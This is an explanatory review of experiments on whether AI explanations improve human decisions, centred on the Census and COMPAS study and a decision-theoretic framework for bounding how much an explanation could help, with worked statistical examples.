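# How far findings on AI explanations and human decisions generalise across explanation techniques, datasets and decision formats

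## What studies of AI explanations and human decisions measure

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to give people reasons for a model's output. Many of the most accurate models are too complex for anyone to see why they produced a given answer, and people who must act on those answers, such as doctors, loan officers and judges, often want to know. In this literature, an explanation is information about why a model made a prediction, shown alongside that prediction. It may be a list of the inputs that most influenced the prediction, an if-then rule, or a few similar cases. Early studies mostly measured whether people understood, liked and trusted explanations. Later experiments test whether people who see an explanation make better decisions, and their results conflict.

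In a typical trial, the participant, usually an online worker earning a few dollars for the session, reads a short profile and predicts an outcome. An invented profile might describe a man of 27, charged with a felony, who has three earlier offences, and ask whether he reoffended within two years. Below it are a model's prediction, "yes", and perhaps a rule, such as that the model predicts "yes" for almost anyone under 30 with more than two earlier offences. The participant chooses yes or no, rates their confidence from 1 to 5, sees the right answer and goes on to the next profile. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020; final version 2021) used this format with small classifiers trained on tables of personal data.

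Researchers randomly assign participants to groups that see different parts of this screen. In the unaided condition, people see only the profile. In the AI-only condition, they also see the prediction. In the explanation condition, they see all three: the profile, the prediction and the explanation.

Suppose the unaided group answers 60% of the questions correctly, the AI-only group 70% and the explanation group 71%. A study with only the unaided and explanation groups would correctly report that explainable AI raised accuracy by 11 points, but ten of those points come from the prediction. The explanation effect, which is the difference in decision quality between the explanation and AI-only conditions, is one point, too small for a study of ordinary size to distinguish from zero. Alufaisan and colleagues remarked that without an AI-only group they would have drawn the "reasonable but flawed"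 inference that explanations help.

The split is not always so uneven. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) asked people whether a plate of food exceeded a given percentage of fat, some with advice from a simulated AI. Unaided participants were right 46% of the time, those given only a recommendation 68%, and those also given an explanation 74%. The AI's answer therefore added 22 percentage points and the explanation another 6, though the two comparison groups had only 18 and 19 people.

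### Accuracy and reliance

The usual main measure is decision accuracy, the share of final answers that are right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, 16 of which measured accuracy. When the answer is a price or a probability, researchers instead measure its distance from the truth. Decision-makers ultimately care about accuracy, but it does not separate following the AI when it is right from following it when it is wrong, which is called overreliance. Rejecting advice that was right is called underreliance.

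For a yes-or-no task the relation is simple. Let *p* be the share of trials on which the AI is right, *a* the share of right advice that people follow, and *b* the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

and the explanation effect on accuracy is *p* times the change in *a*, minus (1 − *p*) times the change in *b*. Now imagine an explanation that merely makes the AI look competent, so that people follow it 5 points more often whether it is right or wrong. With an AI that is right on 80% of trials, accuracy rises by 3 points. With one that is right on 60%, it rises by 1 point, and with one that is right on 40% it falls by 1. Nobody in this example has become any better at telling good advice from bad. An accuracy gain can therefore come from plain deference to a good model, and it will shrink or reverse when the model is worse.

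The agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's, is an imperfect measure of reliance because it includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. For this reason, participants in 20 of the 22 experiments in the review give a first answer, see the AI's advice and can then revise their answer. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant moves to the AI's answer. For numerical answers, the weight of advice is the distance a person moves from their first estimate, divided by the distance between that estimate and the AI's. Someone who first values a flat at $600,000, sees a model's estimate of $1,000,000 and settles on $700,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.25.

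Unlike these measures, two ratios take account of whether the person was right to change their answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both. Relative AI reliance is the share of trials in which the person switched, among those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, among trials where they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Good use of advice requires both to be high, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) applies the same requirement to language models.

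Researchers do not agree on how to count overreliance. Suppose a participant receives wrong advice on ten trials, starts out wrong on six and right on four, and never changes an answer. The older method records six cases of overreliance, because six final answers match the wrong advice. The newer measure, relative self-reliance, gives 4 out of 4, because the participant never abandoned a correct answer. Raees and Papangelis found each approach in ten studies, so "overreliance" may refer to different behaviour in different papers.

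### Confidence, trust and predicting the model

Participants usually report confidence by rating their own answers and trust by rating the system. Both ratings are easy to collect, but an explanation can raise either without changing any decisions. The experiment on plates of food shows that higher trust can even accompany worse decisions. Participants saw two kinds of explanation, a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised and a set of four plates it had classed as similar. They trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale). A designer choosing by trust ratings would therefore have picked the lists, yet on trials where the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly only 48% of the time with the lists, compared with 63% with the similar plates.

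Another common measure is forward simulation, in which participants predict what the model will output. Researchers take success as a sign that the participant understands the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave 200 people synthetic curves with a highlighted region and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would assign. With fully correct highlighting, participants averaged 69%, where guessing gives 50%, but some did very well while others stayed near chance. When the highlighting overlapped only 70% or 55% with the region that mattered, hardly anyone could do the task. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their performance only in the group with fully correct highlighting.

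Being able to predict a model's output is a different skill from deciding well with its help. In an ordinary decision trial, participants already see the model's prediction, so being able to guess it doesn't help by itself. They need a sense of when the prediction is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found this difference in a study of New York apartment prices, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. All participants had advice from a linear regression model with either two or eight inputs, but only some saw its coefficients. People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people with the hidden eight-input model did, but followed it no more closely. When the model badly overpriced an unusual one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, people who could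 see the coefficients corrected the price less than people who could not.

That last result was weaker in a later experiment in the same series, where participants estimated every price before seeing the model. Asking people for an initial answer, which the better measures of reliance require, may itself change how they treat the advice.

Baer and colleagues defend forward simulation as a minimum test because an explanation that cannot help people predict the model in a clean laboratory task is unlikely to help them decide in a messier one. That seems fair, but forward simulation is a poor way to choose between explanations that pass. When Buçinca and colleagues also ran their food task as a prediction task, participants scored 64% with either type of explanation. The difference in how well people caught the AI's errors in the decision task did not appear in the prediction task, and the trust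 ratings came out in the opposite order.

### Better than people alone, or better than either

Studies can also measure human augmentation and human-AI synergy. Human augmentation is how much better people with AI do than people alone. Human-AI synergy is how much better people with AI do than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) calls positive synergy "complementary team performance". If the AI alone is right 75% of the time in the invented experiment above, the explanation group's result could accurately be reported as augmentation of 11 points, synergy of minus 4 points or an explanation effect of plus 1 point.

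In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) describe an experiment, published between 2020 and 2023, that used the same design and the same 73% accurate AI for two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI. The AI augmented their performance by 14 points, but the combination was still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, so the combination was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI's advice.

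Augmentation is the relevant measure when the law requires a person to decide, but an organisation that could hand the task entirely to the AI needs to know about synergy. Far fewer studies report enough to calculate synergy, which requires a measurement of the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from experiments with generative AI, and only 171 came with that measurement. Averages can also hide differences between individuals. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations from a language model, and 24 of the 80 participants who saw a prediction without an explanation were more accurate than the AI that advised them.

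Within one experiment, the explanation effect is the augmentation of the explanation group minus that of the AI-only group, since the unaided score cancels out. The unaided score does not cancel out between experiments, so if studies with explanations report more augmentation than studies without them, the reason may be the explanations, easier tasks, weaker participants or better models.

### What it means for a finding to generalise

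Methodologists call generalisability external validity. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) adopts the standard definition of external validity as how far a finding about cause and effect still applies when the persons, settings, treatments or outcomes differ from those studied. In studies of AI explanations, the persons are the participants, and the treatment is the explanation technique, the method that produces the explanation. The dataset is part of the setting. The response format, the form in which participants must answer (a choice, a probability or a number), belongs with the outcomes. A finding about explanations generalises if the explanation effect keeps its sign and rough size when one of these changes. *Elements of External Validity* treats sign and size as separate goals. Generalising the sign is the more modest goal, but it may be enough for a designer deciding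 whether to show an explanation at all.

Findings of "no effect" need extra care. In the curve-labelling experiment, people with 85% correct highlighting scored 6.6 points below people with fully correct highlighting. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the difference was not statistically significant. But Baer and colleagues had decided in advance that a loss of 10 points would matter, and they called the comparison inconclusive because the interval includes a loss of that size. Many other null results on explanations should also be called inconclusive. A significant result in one study and a null result in another do not establish that the two studies disagree, and *Sign Congruence, External Validity and Replication* shows that even minor differences in design between a study and its replication can introduce a discrepancy.

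To find out whether the effect of explanations depends on a factor such as the dataset, a researcher has to estimate an interaction, which is the difference between the effect on one dataset and the effect on another. The interaction is separate from the average effect, as three invented cases show.

| Case | Dataset A, AI-only → explanation | Dataset B, AI-only → explanation | Average effect | Interaction (A minus B) |
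|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect | 70% → 72% (+2) | 60% → 62% (+2) | +2 | 0 |
| Different size | 70% → 74% (+4) | 60% → 60% (0) | +2 | 4 |
| Different sign | 70% → 76% (+6) | 60% → 58% (−2) | +2 | 8 |

People do worse on dataset B in every row, but this does not affect the interaction. Only the finding in the first row generalises from one dataset to the other. If a paper reported just the average, all three rows would look the same.

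How much explanations help may depend on the dataset. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments in which an AI helped people classify text. Explanations reliably improved decisions about whether a text was deceptive, but did little for decisions about whether it was positive or negative. However, these were separate experiments that differed in more than the dataset.

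Detecting an interaction also takes more participants than detecting an average effect of the same size. With 50 people in each of the four groups and scores that vary by about 10 points from person to person, the average effect in the table has a standard error of 1.4 points and the interaction has one of 2.8. A true interaction of 4 points, as in the second row, would reach significance in only about three out of ten such experiments. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect would take four times as many participants. The average effect also depends on how participants are split between the datasets. In the third row, it would be +4 if three quarters of the participants had worked on dataset A and zero if three quarters had worked on dataset B.

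## The Census and COMPAS experiment and the limits its authors stated

By 2020 a handful of experiments had compared AI advice with and without explanations, with mixed results. Explanations helped people judge the fat in a plate of food and spot fake hotel reviews. They did not help people value apartments, estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend or a loan would go bad, or guess whether a stranger had a high income. The studies in which explanations helped used pictures or text and asked for a simple choice between two answers. The others used tables of facts, and either asked for a number or let people revise a choice after seeing the model's prediction.

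Alufaisan and colleagues, a team from the US Army Research Laboratory, the University of Texas at Dallas and Saudi Aramco, combined tabular data with a simple choice. Their published paper presents this combination as a way to find out which difference between earlier studies explained their conflicting results. If explanations helped, that would suggest the simple choice was the reason for the earlier successes. If they did not, that would suggest the type of data mattered. But the team ran the experiment in January 2020, and their preprint from that June reports the same results without mentioning the conflict, so they seem to have added this comparison after collecting the data.

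### Design

The team recruited 300 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid each $4. Each of the two datasets had an unaided, an AI-only and an explanation condition, with 50 workers in each. After ten practice rounds, participants judged 50 profiles and learned the right answer after each one. The median session took 18 minutes, or about 18 seconds per profile.

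The COMPAS dataset, named after a risk-scoring system used in American courts, covers 6,479 criminal defendants. Participants judged whether a defendant had reoffended within two years. The Census dataset covers 32,561 people from 1994 census records, and participants judged whether a person's income was above $88,000, a cut-off the team raised from the original $50,000 to allow for inflation. Each answer was correct on half the trials, so guessing would score 50%.

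For each dataset, the team tried four kinds of classifier and kept the most accurate. They used a small neural network for Census and a support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary between two classes, for COMPAS. Each participant received a separate random sample of 50 profiles, so the AI's accuracy varied slightly from person to person, averaging 83.9% on Census and 69.2% on COMPAS.

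The explanations were anchors, which are if-then rules under which the model's prediction stays almost unchanged whatever the other inputs are. Alufaisan and colleagues called them one of the best techniques available because earlier research had found that people predict a model's output more precisely with anchors than with lists of weighted features. This result about forward simulation isn't evidence that anchors improve decisions. A reader can learn from an anchor when the model would give the same answer again, but that is little direct help in judging whether the answer is right.

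### Results

The published paper shows most of the group averages only in a chart. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) gives a number for every group, which makes the pattern easier to see.

| | Census | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs listed in the paper | 12 | 6 |
| Model | Neural network | Support vector machine |
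| AI alone | 83.9% | 69.2% |
| Unaided condition | 64% | 63.7% |
| AI-only condition | 70% | 63.9% |
| Explanation condition | 73% | 60% |

On Census, both groups with AI advice did significantly better than the unaided group. The explanation group scored about 3 points more than the AI-only group, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.28). On COMPAS, the three groups did not differ significantly (all p-values above 0.75). Of the two datasets, only Census therefore supports the abstract's statement that AI predictions tend to improve accuracy.

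The effect of the AI condition depended on the dataset (interaction p < 0.001). The test compared all three conditions together, and Alufaisan and colleagues attribute the interaction to the large gain from AI advice on Census. They did not separately test whether the effect of explanations differed between the datasets.

Only 14 of the 200 participants who saw AI predictions were more accurate than the AI. The team had expected explanations to help people beat the AI, but ten of the 14 were in the AI-only group on COMPAS, three were in the explanation group on COMPAS and one was in the explanation group on Census. These numbers are too small to show that explanations hurt, particularly as a person can beat a 69% accurate model over 50 trials partly by luck.

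Explanations did not significantly change confidence or response time either. Participants took about 1.6 seconds longer per decision on Census than on COMPAS, probably because there was more to read, but the rule added no meaningful time. Participants may have understood it quickly, or many may have skipped it.

In comments that participants wrote afterwards, reported in the preprint's supplement, 34 of the 100 people in the explanation groups mentioned using the AI, compared with 21 of 100 in the AI-only groups. The rules may therefore have drawn some attention to the AI, though people who mentioned it were about as accurate as those who said they had relied on the profile or their gut. Another 69 of the 300 participants left the comment blank or wrote nonsense, and their accuracy was close to chance in some groups. If a quarter of a sample ignores the task, an explanation that raises everyone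 else's accuracy by 4 points will raise the sample's average by only 3.

### Did people notice when the AI was wrong?

Participants gave the same answer as the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and explanations did not change this. Alufaisan and colleagues took the difference as a sign that people could tell, to some extent, when the AI had made a mistake.

Higher agreement with the AI when it was right than when it was wrong does not show that participants relied on it selectively. They saw the prediction before answering and never gave a first answer of their own, so the only measure of reliance was the agreement fraction. Someone who ignored the AI and got 64% of the profiles right, with mistakes unrelated to the model's, would agree with it on 64% of the trials where it was right. They would also agree on 36% of the trials where it was wrong, because they would be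 wrong on those too. In practice, people and models tend to get some of the same cases wrong, which would narrow the gap but not necessarily close it.

For the same reason, the experiment cannot say whether anchors reduced overreliance.

### How much the null result rules out

Alufaisan and colleagues wrote that low statistical power did not explain why they found no meaningful effect of explanations. They had chosen 50 people per group so the whole design had at least an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. In psychology, "medium" usually means half a standard deviation, which here would be about 5 percentage points. They did not state what size of effect would matter in practice.

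A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how large an effect the experiment could have missed. Participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 10 points. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of a difference between two groups is 10 × √(2/50), or 2 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points either side of the estimate. On Census, it runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 7. If explanations truly added 3 points, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in three, and less often after correcting for multiple comparisons.

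A gain of 7 points would be larger than the benefit of AI advice on Census, which was about 6 points. It would also be larger than the 6 points that explanations added in the experiment on plates of food. The Census finding is therefore compatible with the food result, which is one of the positive results it supposedly contradicts. By the standard that Baer and colleagues applied to their own curve-labelling experiment, the Census comparison would be inconclusive for anyone who cares about effects smaller than 7 points.

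The COMPAS result is harder to interpret. In the table, explanations lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and Schemmer and colleagues calculated a confidence interval for this loss that excludes zero. But Alufaisan and colleagues reported p-values above 0.75 for every comparison on COMPAS. They used Tukey's test, which requires stronger evidence because it corrects for multiple comparisons, but a gap of 3.9 points should still have produced a much smaller p-value. Schemmer and colleagues probably read most of their numbers off the chart, since their standard deviations correspond to error bars of exactly 2, 3 or 3.5 points, except in the unaided COMPAS group, for which the original paper gives exact figures. A small misreading could explain the discrepancy, so the actual drop on COMPAS may well be smaller than 3.9 points.

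This matters for whether the finding generalises even between these two datasets. If explanations added 3 points on Census and subtracted 3.9 on COMPAS, their effect differed by about 7 points, give or take 5.5, and changed sign. An average close to zero would hide this. If the loss on COMPAS was 1 point, the data would fit a single small effect on both datasets about as well as two different effects. Publishing the exact group averages would largely settle the question.

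Later pooled evidence suggests that an experiment of this size was unlikely to detect a typical effect. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined this experiment with others and estimated that explanations improve performance by 0.09 standard deviations over AI predictions alone. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that is about 0.9 points of accuracy. An experiment would need roughly 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

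### Why AI advice helped on only one dataset

Unaided participants were about equally accurate on both tasks, but the AI was about 20 points more accurate than they were on Census and only 5.5 points more accurate on COMPAS. People who followed good and bad advice alike would therefore have gained far more on Census. This difference in the AI's advantage is probably the simplest explanation for the dataset effect, and it does not depend on whether the data are intuitive.

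Alufaisan and colleagues make a similar point when they call AI accuracy the strongest predictor of participants' accuracy. Among people who saw predictions, it accounted for 28% of the variation in their accuracy, and adding an explanation made no significant difference. However, the regression cannot cleanly separate the effect of AI accuracy from that of the dataset. About three quarters of the variation in AI accuracy came from the 15-point gap between the two models (again a calculation from the published figures), and the rest from the random draw of profiles.

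The random draw is an imperfect natural experiment. Within each dataset, it gave some people a better AI than others, but a draw on which the model does well is also likely to contain more straightforward profiles, such as a defendant with a dozen earlier offences. People would find these easier even without advice. The team could have checked for this by working out how accurate the model would have been on the random draws that the unaided group judged. If unaided people also scored higher on the draws where the model did well, easy profiles would explain part of the relationship. The team left this group out of the regression on the grounds that AI accuracy is irrelevant to people who see no prediction.

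The datasets differed in more than AI accuracy. Census profiles had about twice as many inputs. (The published paper gives totals of 14 for Census and 7 for COMPAS, but it lists only 12 for Census, and the seven for COMPAS appear to include the outcome.) The Census model was a neural network with 12 inputs and the COMPAS model was a support vector machine with six, so the rules extracted from them may have differed in length. Participants may also know more about what people earn than about who reoffends.

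Errors in the recorded outcomes are another possible cause, because they would make any improvement look smaller. If one outcome in ten were wrong at random, a true gain of 5 points would appear as 4, because some correct decisions would count as mistakes and some mistakes as correct. Fairness researchers often use COMPAS as a benchmark, and *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) repeats a warning by Bao and colleagues that the dataset lacks reliable ground truth.

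Because the two datasets differ in all these ways, no analysis of the results can identify the cause. A better design would vary one property at a time, for example by choosing profiles so that the AI is right on 75% of them in both datasets. Researchers can also set the advice themselves, as Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) did in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, using profiles derived from COMPAS.

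### The conjecture about intuitive data

Alufaisan and colleagues found no clear benefit from explanations in a simple two-choice task, so they concluded that the task's simplicity did not explain the earlier positive results. They suggested instead that explanations may improve performance only with "highly intuitive datasets", and left this for future work to test.

The first step is weaker than it looks, because the Census interval includes the gain found with plates of food. Even a precise null result would show only that a simple choice is not enough by itself to produce a gain, and the response format could still matter in combination with the type of data. To separate the effects of format and data, researchers would also need to test pictures or text with a numerical answer, and none of the studies that Alufaisan and colleagues compared did so.

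The paper does not define "intuitive" either. It cannot mean easy for unaided people, who did worse on the plates of food, and on the fake hotel reviews that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, than on either Census or COMPAS. A more promising reading is that people can check some explanations against what is in front of them. Someone told that the AI has recognised avocado on a plate can look for the avocado. Someone told that the AI predicts "yes" for anyone under 30 with more than two earlier offences can confirm that the rule applies to this defendant, but cannot tell whether it is a good rule. If so, the conjecture is as much about the explanation technique as the dataset.

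### The stated limitations

The preprint has no paragraph on limitations and does not mention intuitive data. In it, Alufaisan and colleagues also claimed that theirs was, as far as they knew, the first work on whether explainable AI improves human decisions. They dropped that claim from the version published in May 2021 and added a short paragraph warning that the findings have limited generalisability to other datasets and explanation techniques. They wrote that the effect of explanations may depend on the explanation technique, the properties of the dataset and the task, such as making probabilistic predictions rather than two-choice decisions.

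The experiment provides very little evidence about these factors, which come from comparing it with earlier studies. All participants who received explanations saw anchors, and everyone chose between two answers, so the results cannot show whether another technique or response format would have changed the outcome. The dataset varied, but the AI's accuracy and much else varied with it.

The paragraph omits AI accuracy, although it was the strongest predictor of how well people did in the paper's analysis. It also omits that the participants were lay people, which is mentioned elsewhere in the paper. A judge or loan officer who knows the subject might use the same rule differently. The data give good support to the paper's conclusion that nobody should assume an explanation will improve decisions without measuring them.

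## How much an explanation could improve a decision

Explanations made no clear difference in the Census and COMPAS experiment, and the reason is not clear from the result alone. Anchors may be a poor technique, participants may have ignored them, or participants' decisions may have had little room to improve. To tell the last possibility from the others, a researcher needs to know how well anyone could have done with the information on the screen.

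Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman use decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to calculate how much an explanation could improve a decision. Their method compares what people gain from an explanation with what a perfect decision-maker would gain from the facts of each case. They released the paper, *Explanations are a Means to an End*, in 2025 and published a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

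### Describing a task as a decision problem

A decision problem has a set of actions, a set of states of the world, and a utility function *u*(*a*, *s*), which gives the score for taking action *a* when the true state is *s*. On COMPAS, the actions are answering "yes" or "no", and the state is whether the defendant reoffended. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score equals accuracy. A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy needs a different utility function, because missing a disease and operating on a healthy patient do different amounts of harm.

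The decision-maker does not know the state but sees signals that bear on it. In a typical trial, these are the features *X* (the profile), the model's prediction *Ŷ* and the explanation *Z*. The last component is the joint distribution of signals and states, which is how often each combination occurs. Researchers estimate it from past cases with known outcomes.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman then imagine an ideal agent who knows the joint distribution. When the agent sees a particular signal *v*, it works out how likely each state is, calculates the expected utility of every action and takes the best one. Averaging over all the signals it might see gives the best expected score that a signal *V* allows:

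*R*(*V*) = average over *v* of [ max over *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) | *V* = *v* ) ]

An agent with no signal knows only the prior, which is how common each state is overall. It has to take the same action every time, so its best expected score is

*R*(∅) = max over *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) )

A small example has four equally likely kinds of case and a yes-or-no question, with accuracy as the score.

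| Case | Chance that "yes" is right | Best answer | Accuracy of the best answer | Explanation shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | 90% | "Clear" |
| 2 | 0.6 | Yes | 60% | "Unclear" |
| 3 | 0.4 | No | 60% | "Unclear" |
| 4 | 0.1 | No | 90% | "Clear" |

Over all four cases, "yes" is right half the time, so someone who knows only the prior scores *R*(∅) = 50%. Someone who can tell the four cases apart gives the best answer in each and scores *R*(*X*) = (90 + 60 + 60 + 90) / 4 = 75%. Nobody can do better from these features, because the remaining errors are due to chance.

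The explanation in the last column only separates clear cases from unclear ones. "Yes" is right for half of the cases in each group, so an agent who sees only this label can do no better than guessing, and *R*(*Z*) = 50%.

### Three values of an explanation

The explanation can still help someone who struggles with the features. Suppose a person has time to study only half of the profiles and guesses the rest. The example leaves out the AI's prediction to keep the arithmetic simple. Without the explanation, they pick the profiles to study at random. They get 75% of those right and 50% of the others, or 62.5% overall. With the explanation, they can study the clear cases, where reading the profile improves accuracy most. They get 90% of the clear cases and 50% of the unclear ones right, or 70% overall.

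But the person might just as naturally decide that the unclear cases need more attention. They would then get 60% of the unclear cases right and only 50% of the clear ones, for an average of 55%. The same explanation on the same task now lowers accuracy by 7.5 points instead of raising it by 7.5, purely because the person used it differently.

Guo and colleagues define three values, shown below for this example. *H* is the person's own judgement without the explanation, and *B* is the average score people actually achieve.

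| Value of the explanation | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅) | 75 − 50 = 25 points |
| Human-complementary | *R*(*H*, *X*) − *R*(*H*) | 75 − 62.5 = 12.5 points |
| Behavioural | *B* with explanation − *B* without | +7.5 or −7.5 points |

The theoretic value is how much the features of each case are worth to an ideal agent. It limits how much an explanation can help by drawing out information in the features. The human-complementary value is how much the features are still worth when the agent can already see the person's own answers. It builds on *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), which measured how much a signal could add to the decisions of a human, an AI or a team of both. The behavioural value is the one that experiments measure. If both groups see the AI's prediction, it is the explanation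 effect, with utility as the measure of decision quality.

The human-complementary value rests on the assumption that people's answers reveal everything they know. Yes-or-no answers do not, because someone who is certain and someone who is barely leaning towards "yes" both answer "yes". People may therefore look less informed than they are, and the room for improvement may look larger than it is.

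The behavioural value can exceed the theoretic one. Suppose 90% of the transactions that a clerk checks are honest. Passing all of them scores 90%, so the transactions' features can add at most 10 points to that score. A suspicious clerk might score 70% without explanations and 85% with them. The explanations then add 15 points, but the clerk still scores 5 points less than by passing every transaction unread.

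An ideal agent never loses from extra information, because it can ignore whatever does not help, but people can lose from it. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (2026) proves this with an example of a decision-maker who usually picks the better of two options but errs more often when they are close in value. This person is worse off on average with full information about the state than with a signal that hides part of it.

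### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from the explanation itself

Most explanation techniques take the features and the model's prediction and compute something from them, such as a list of weights. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation of this kind adds nothing for an ideal agent who already has both:

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

The same features and prediction always produce the same explanation. Once the agent has seen the features and prediction, the explanation cannot change how likely the agent thinks each state is, so it cannot change the best action.

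The formal proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. One signal is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce it from the other, perhaps with added noise, without using the true state. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) states that Blackwell's theorem implies an ideal agent does at least as well with the original signal as with the garbled one in any decision problem. Anyone with the features and prediction can generate the explanation, and anyone with all three can discard it. The set with the explanation and the set without it are therefore garblings of each other, so an ideal agent does equally well with either. The result also covers techniques that use random sampling, such as LIME, because a garbling may include noise.

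*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) had already pointed out that an explanation gives no new information to an ideal agent who can see the features, because the model computes it from those features. This does not show that explanations cannot help people. The same argument applies to the AI's prediction, yet people on Census scored about 6 points higher when they had it.

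Two assumptions separate this agent from a real decision-maker. The first is that it knows the joint distribution. Hardly any participants in experiments do, and Hullman complains in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that researchers often do not even describe how they will score the answers. Assuming this knowledge matters a good deal for example-based explanations. Seeing three similar loan applicants who all defaulted could teach a new loan officer quite a lot, but it teaches the ideal agent nothing because the agent already knows how often such applicants default.

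The second assumption is that the decision-maker sees every feature that the model uses. If a loan model uses an earlier default that is missing from the officer's screen, an explanation that lists "earlier default" gives the officer a new fact, and the proposition no longer applies. Conversely, a doctor may notice that a patient looks pale when the model has only the X-ray. An explanation computed from the X-ray is still redundant for an ideal doctor, but this doctor can score above *R*(*X*), so *R*(*X*) is no longer a ceiling. Online experiments mostly avoid the problem because everyone works from the same screen, but it does arise in hospitals and courts.

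### What an explanation can correct

When people can see all the features, an explanation computed from those features can help only by correcting how people use the information. They often use it poorly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that people may misinterpret AI recommendations or give them too much or too little weight.

Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect decision-maker whom an explanation could help. A "misinformed" agent sees the features but misjudges what they imply. An explanation helps this agent if it is easier to interpret correctly than the features, as a short list of important inputs may be for someone facing thirty columns of figures. A "misoptimising" agent has the right beliefs but acts on them erratically, perhaps for lack of time. This agent can use an explanation to decide when to adopt the model's answer, for example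 by checking whether the inputs that most influenced the model are those the agent would have picked.

When people check a model's reasons against their own, the check is only as reliable as their knowledge. If people and the model share a misconception, such as that long hotel reviews are always genuine, their reasons will match when both are wrong, and the explanation will make people more confident in the mistake.

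Someone who knows nothing about how the features relate to the outcome has no grounds for accepting or rejecting the model's reasons. According to Guo and colleagues, such a person needs an explanation that directly conveys something about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is right. In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman calls it ironic that researchers often leave measures of uncertainty out of explainable AI.

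This argument makes the conjecture that explanations help only with "intuitive" data more precise. On this view, explanations help only when people know enough about how features relate to outcomes to notice when the model's reasons are bad.

### Estimates for real tasks

The 2025 version of the paper applied the calculation to house prices in Ames, Iowa. The decision-maker estimated a sale price from the year built, the number of bedrooms and the outer wall material. Seeing these features cut the ideal agent's average error by 24.2 percentage points compared with knowing only the distribution of prices. When the agent already had a person's estimate, the features cut the error by only 9 points, because the estimate contained much of the same information.

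However, Guo and colleagues generated the "human" estimates with a linear formula fitted to actual sale prices, without any human participants. Real people probably use the three features less well, which would leave more than 9 points of room for improvement.

The radiology example in the 2026 version uses chest X-rays from a hospital database. The state is whether the patient has a heart problem, which the team inferred from two blood tests, and the action is whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. Not ordering one always scores ε, a fixed value between 0 and 1, so an ideal doctor orders a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is at least ε. Guo and colleagues estimate the room for improvement at about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline score. They reason that this is enough to make a study of explanations worth running. The example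 is not itself such a study, and its doctors are again simulated, by a rule-based program that turned findings from radiologists' written reports into biopsy decisions.

Because every X-ray is unique, an ideal agent that learned from past data could memorise which image went with which outcome and appear perfect. To prevent this, the team sorted similar images into between 10 and 100 groups and let the agent see only the group. They looked for the finest grouping whose score held up on new cases. Grouping discards detail, so the resulting ceiling may be too low. In the 2025 version, the team warns that people who see the original images could exceed it.

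### Two earlier experiments, reanalysed

Guo and colleagues also applied the framework to two experiments with real participants. In Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a linear classifier. In one task from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people judged whether a review was positive or negative, with help from RoBERTa, a neural language model.

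| Task | Explanation | Behavioural value |
|---|---|---|
| Deception detection | Heatmap of the ten words with the most weight | 0.10 |
| Deception detection | Two similar reviews | 0.08 |
| Deception detection | Heatmap of randomly chosen words | 0.07 |
| Sentiment classification | Highlighted words, chosen in four ways | −0.02 to 0.01 |

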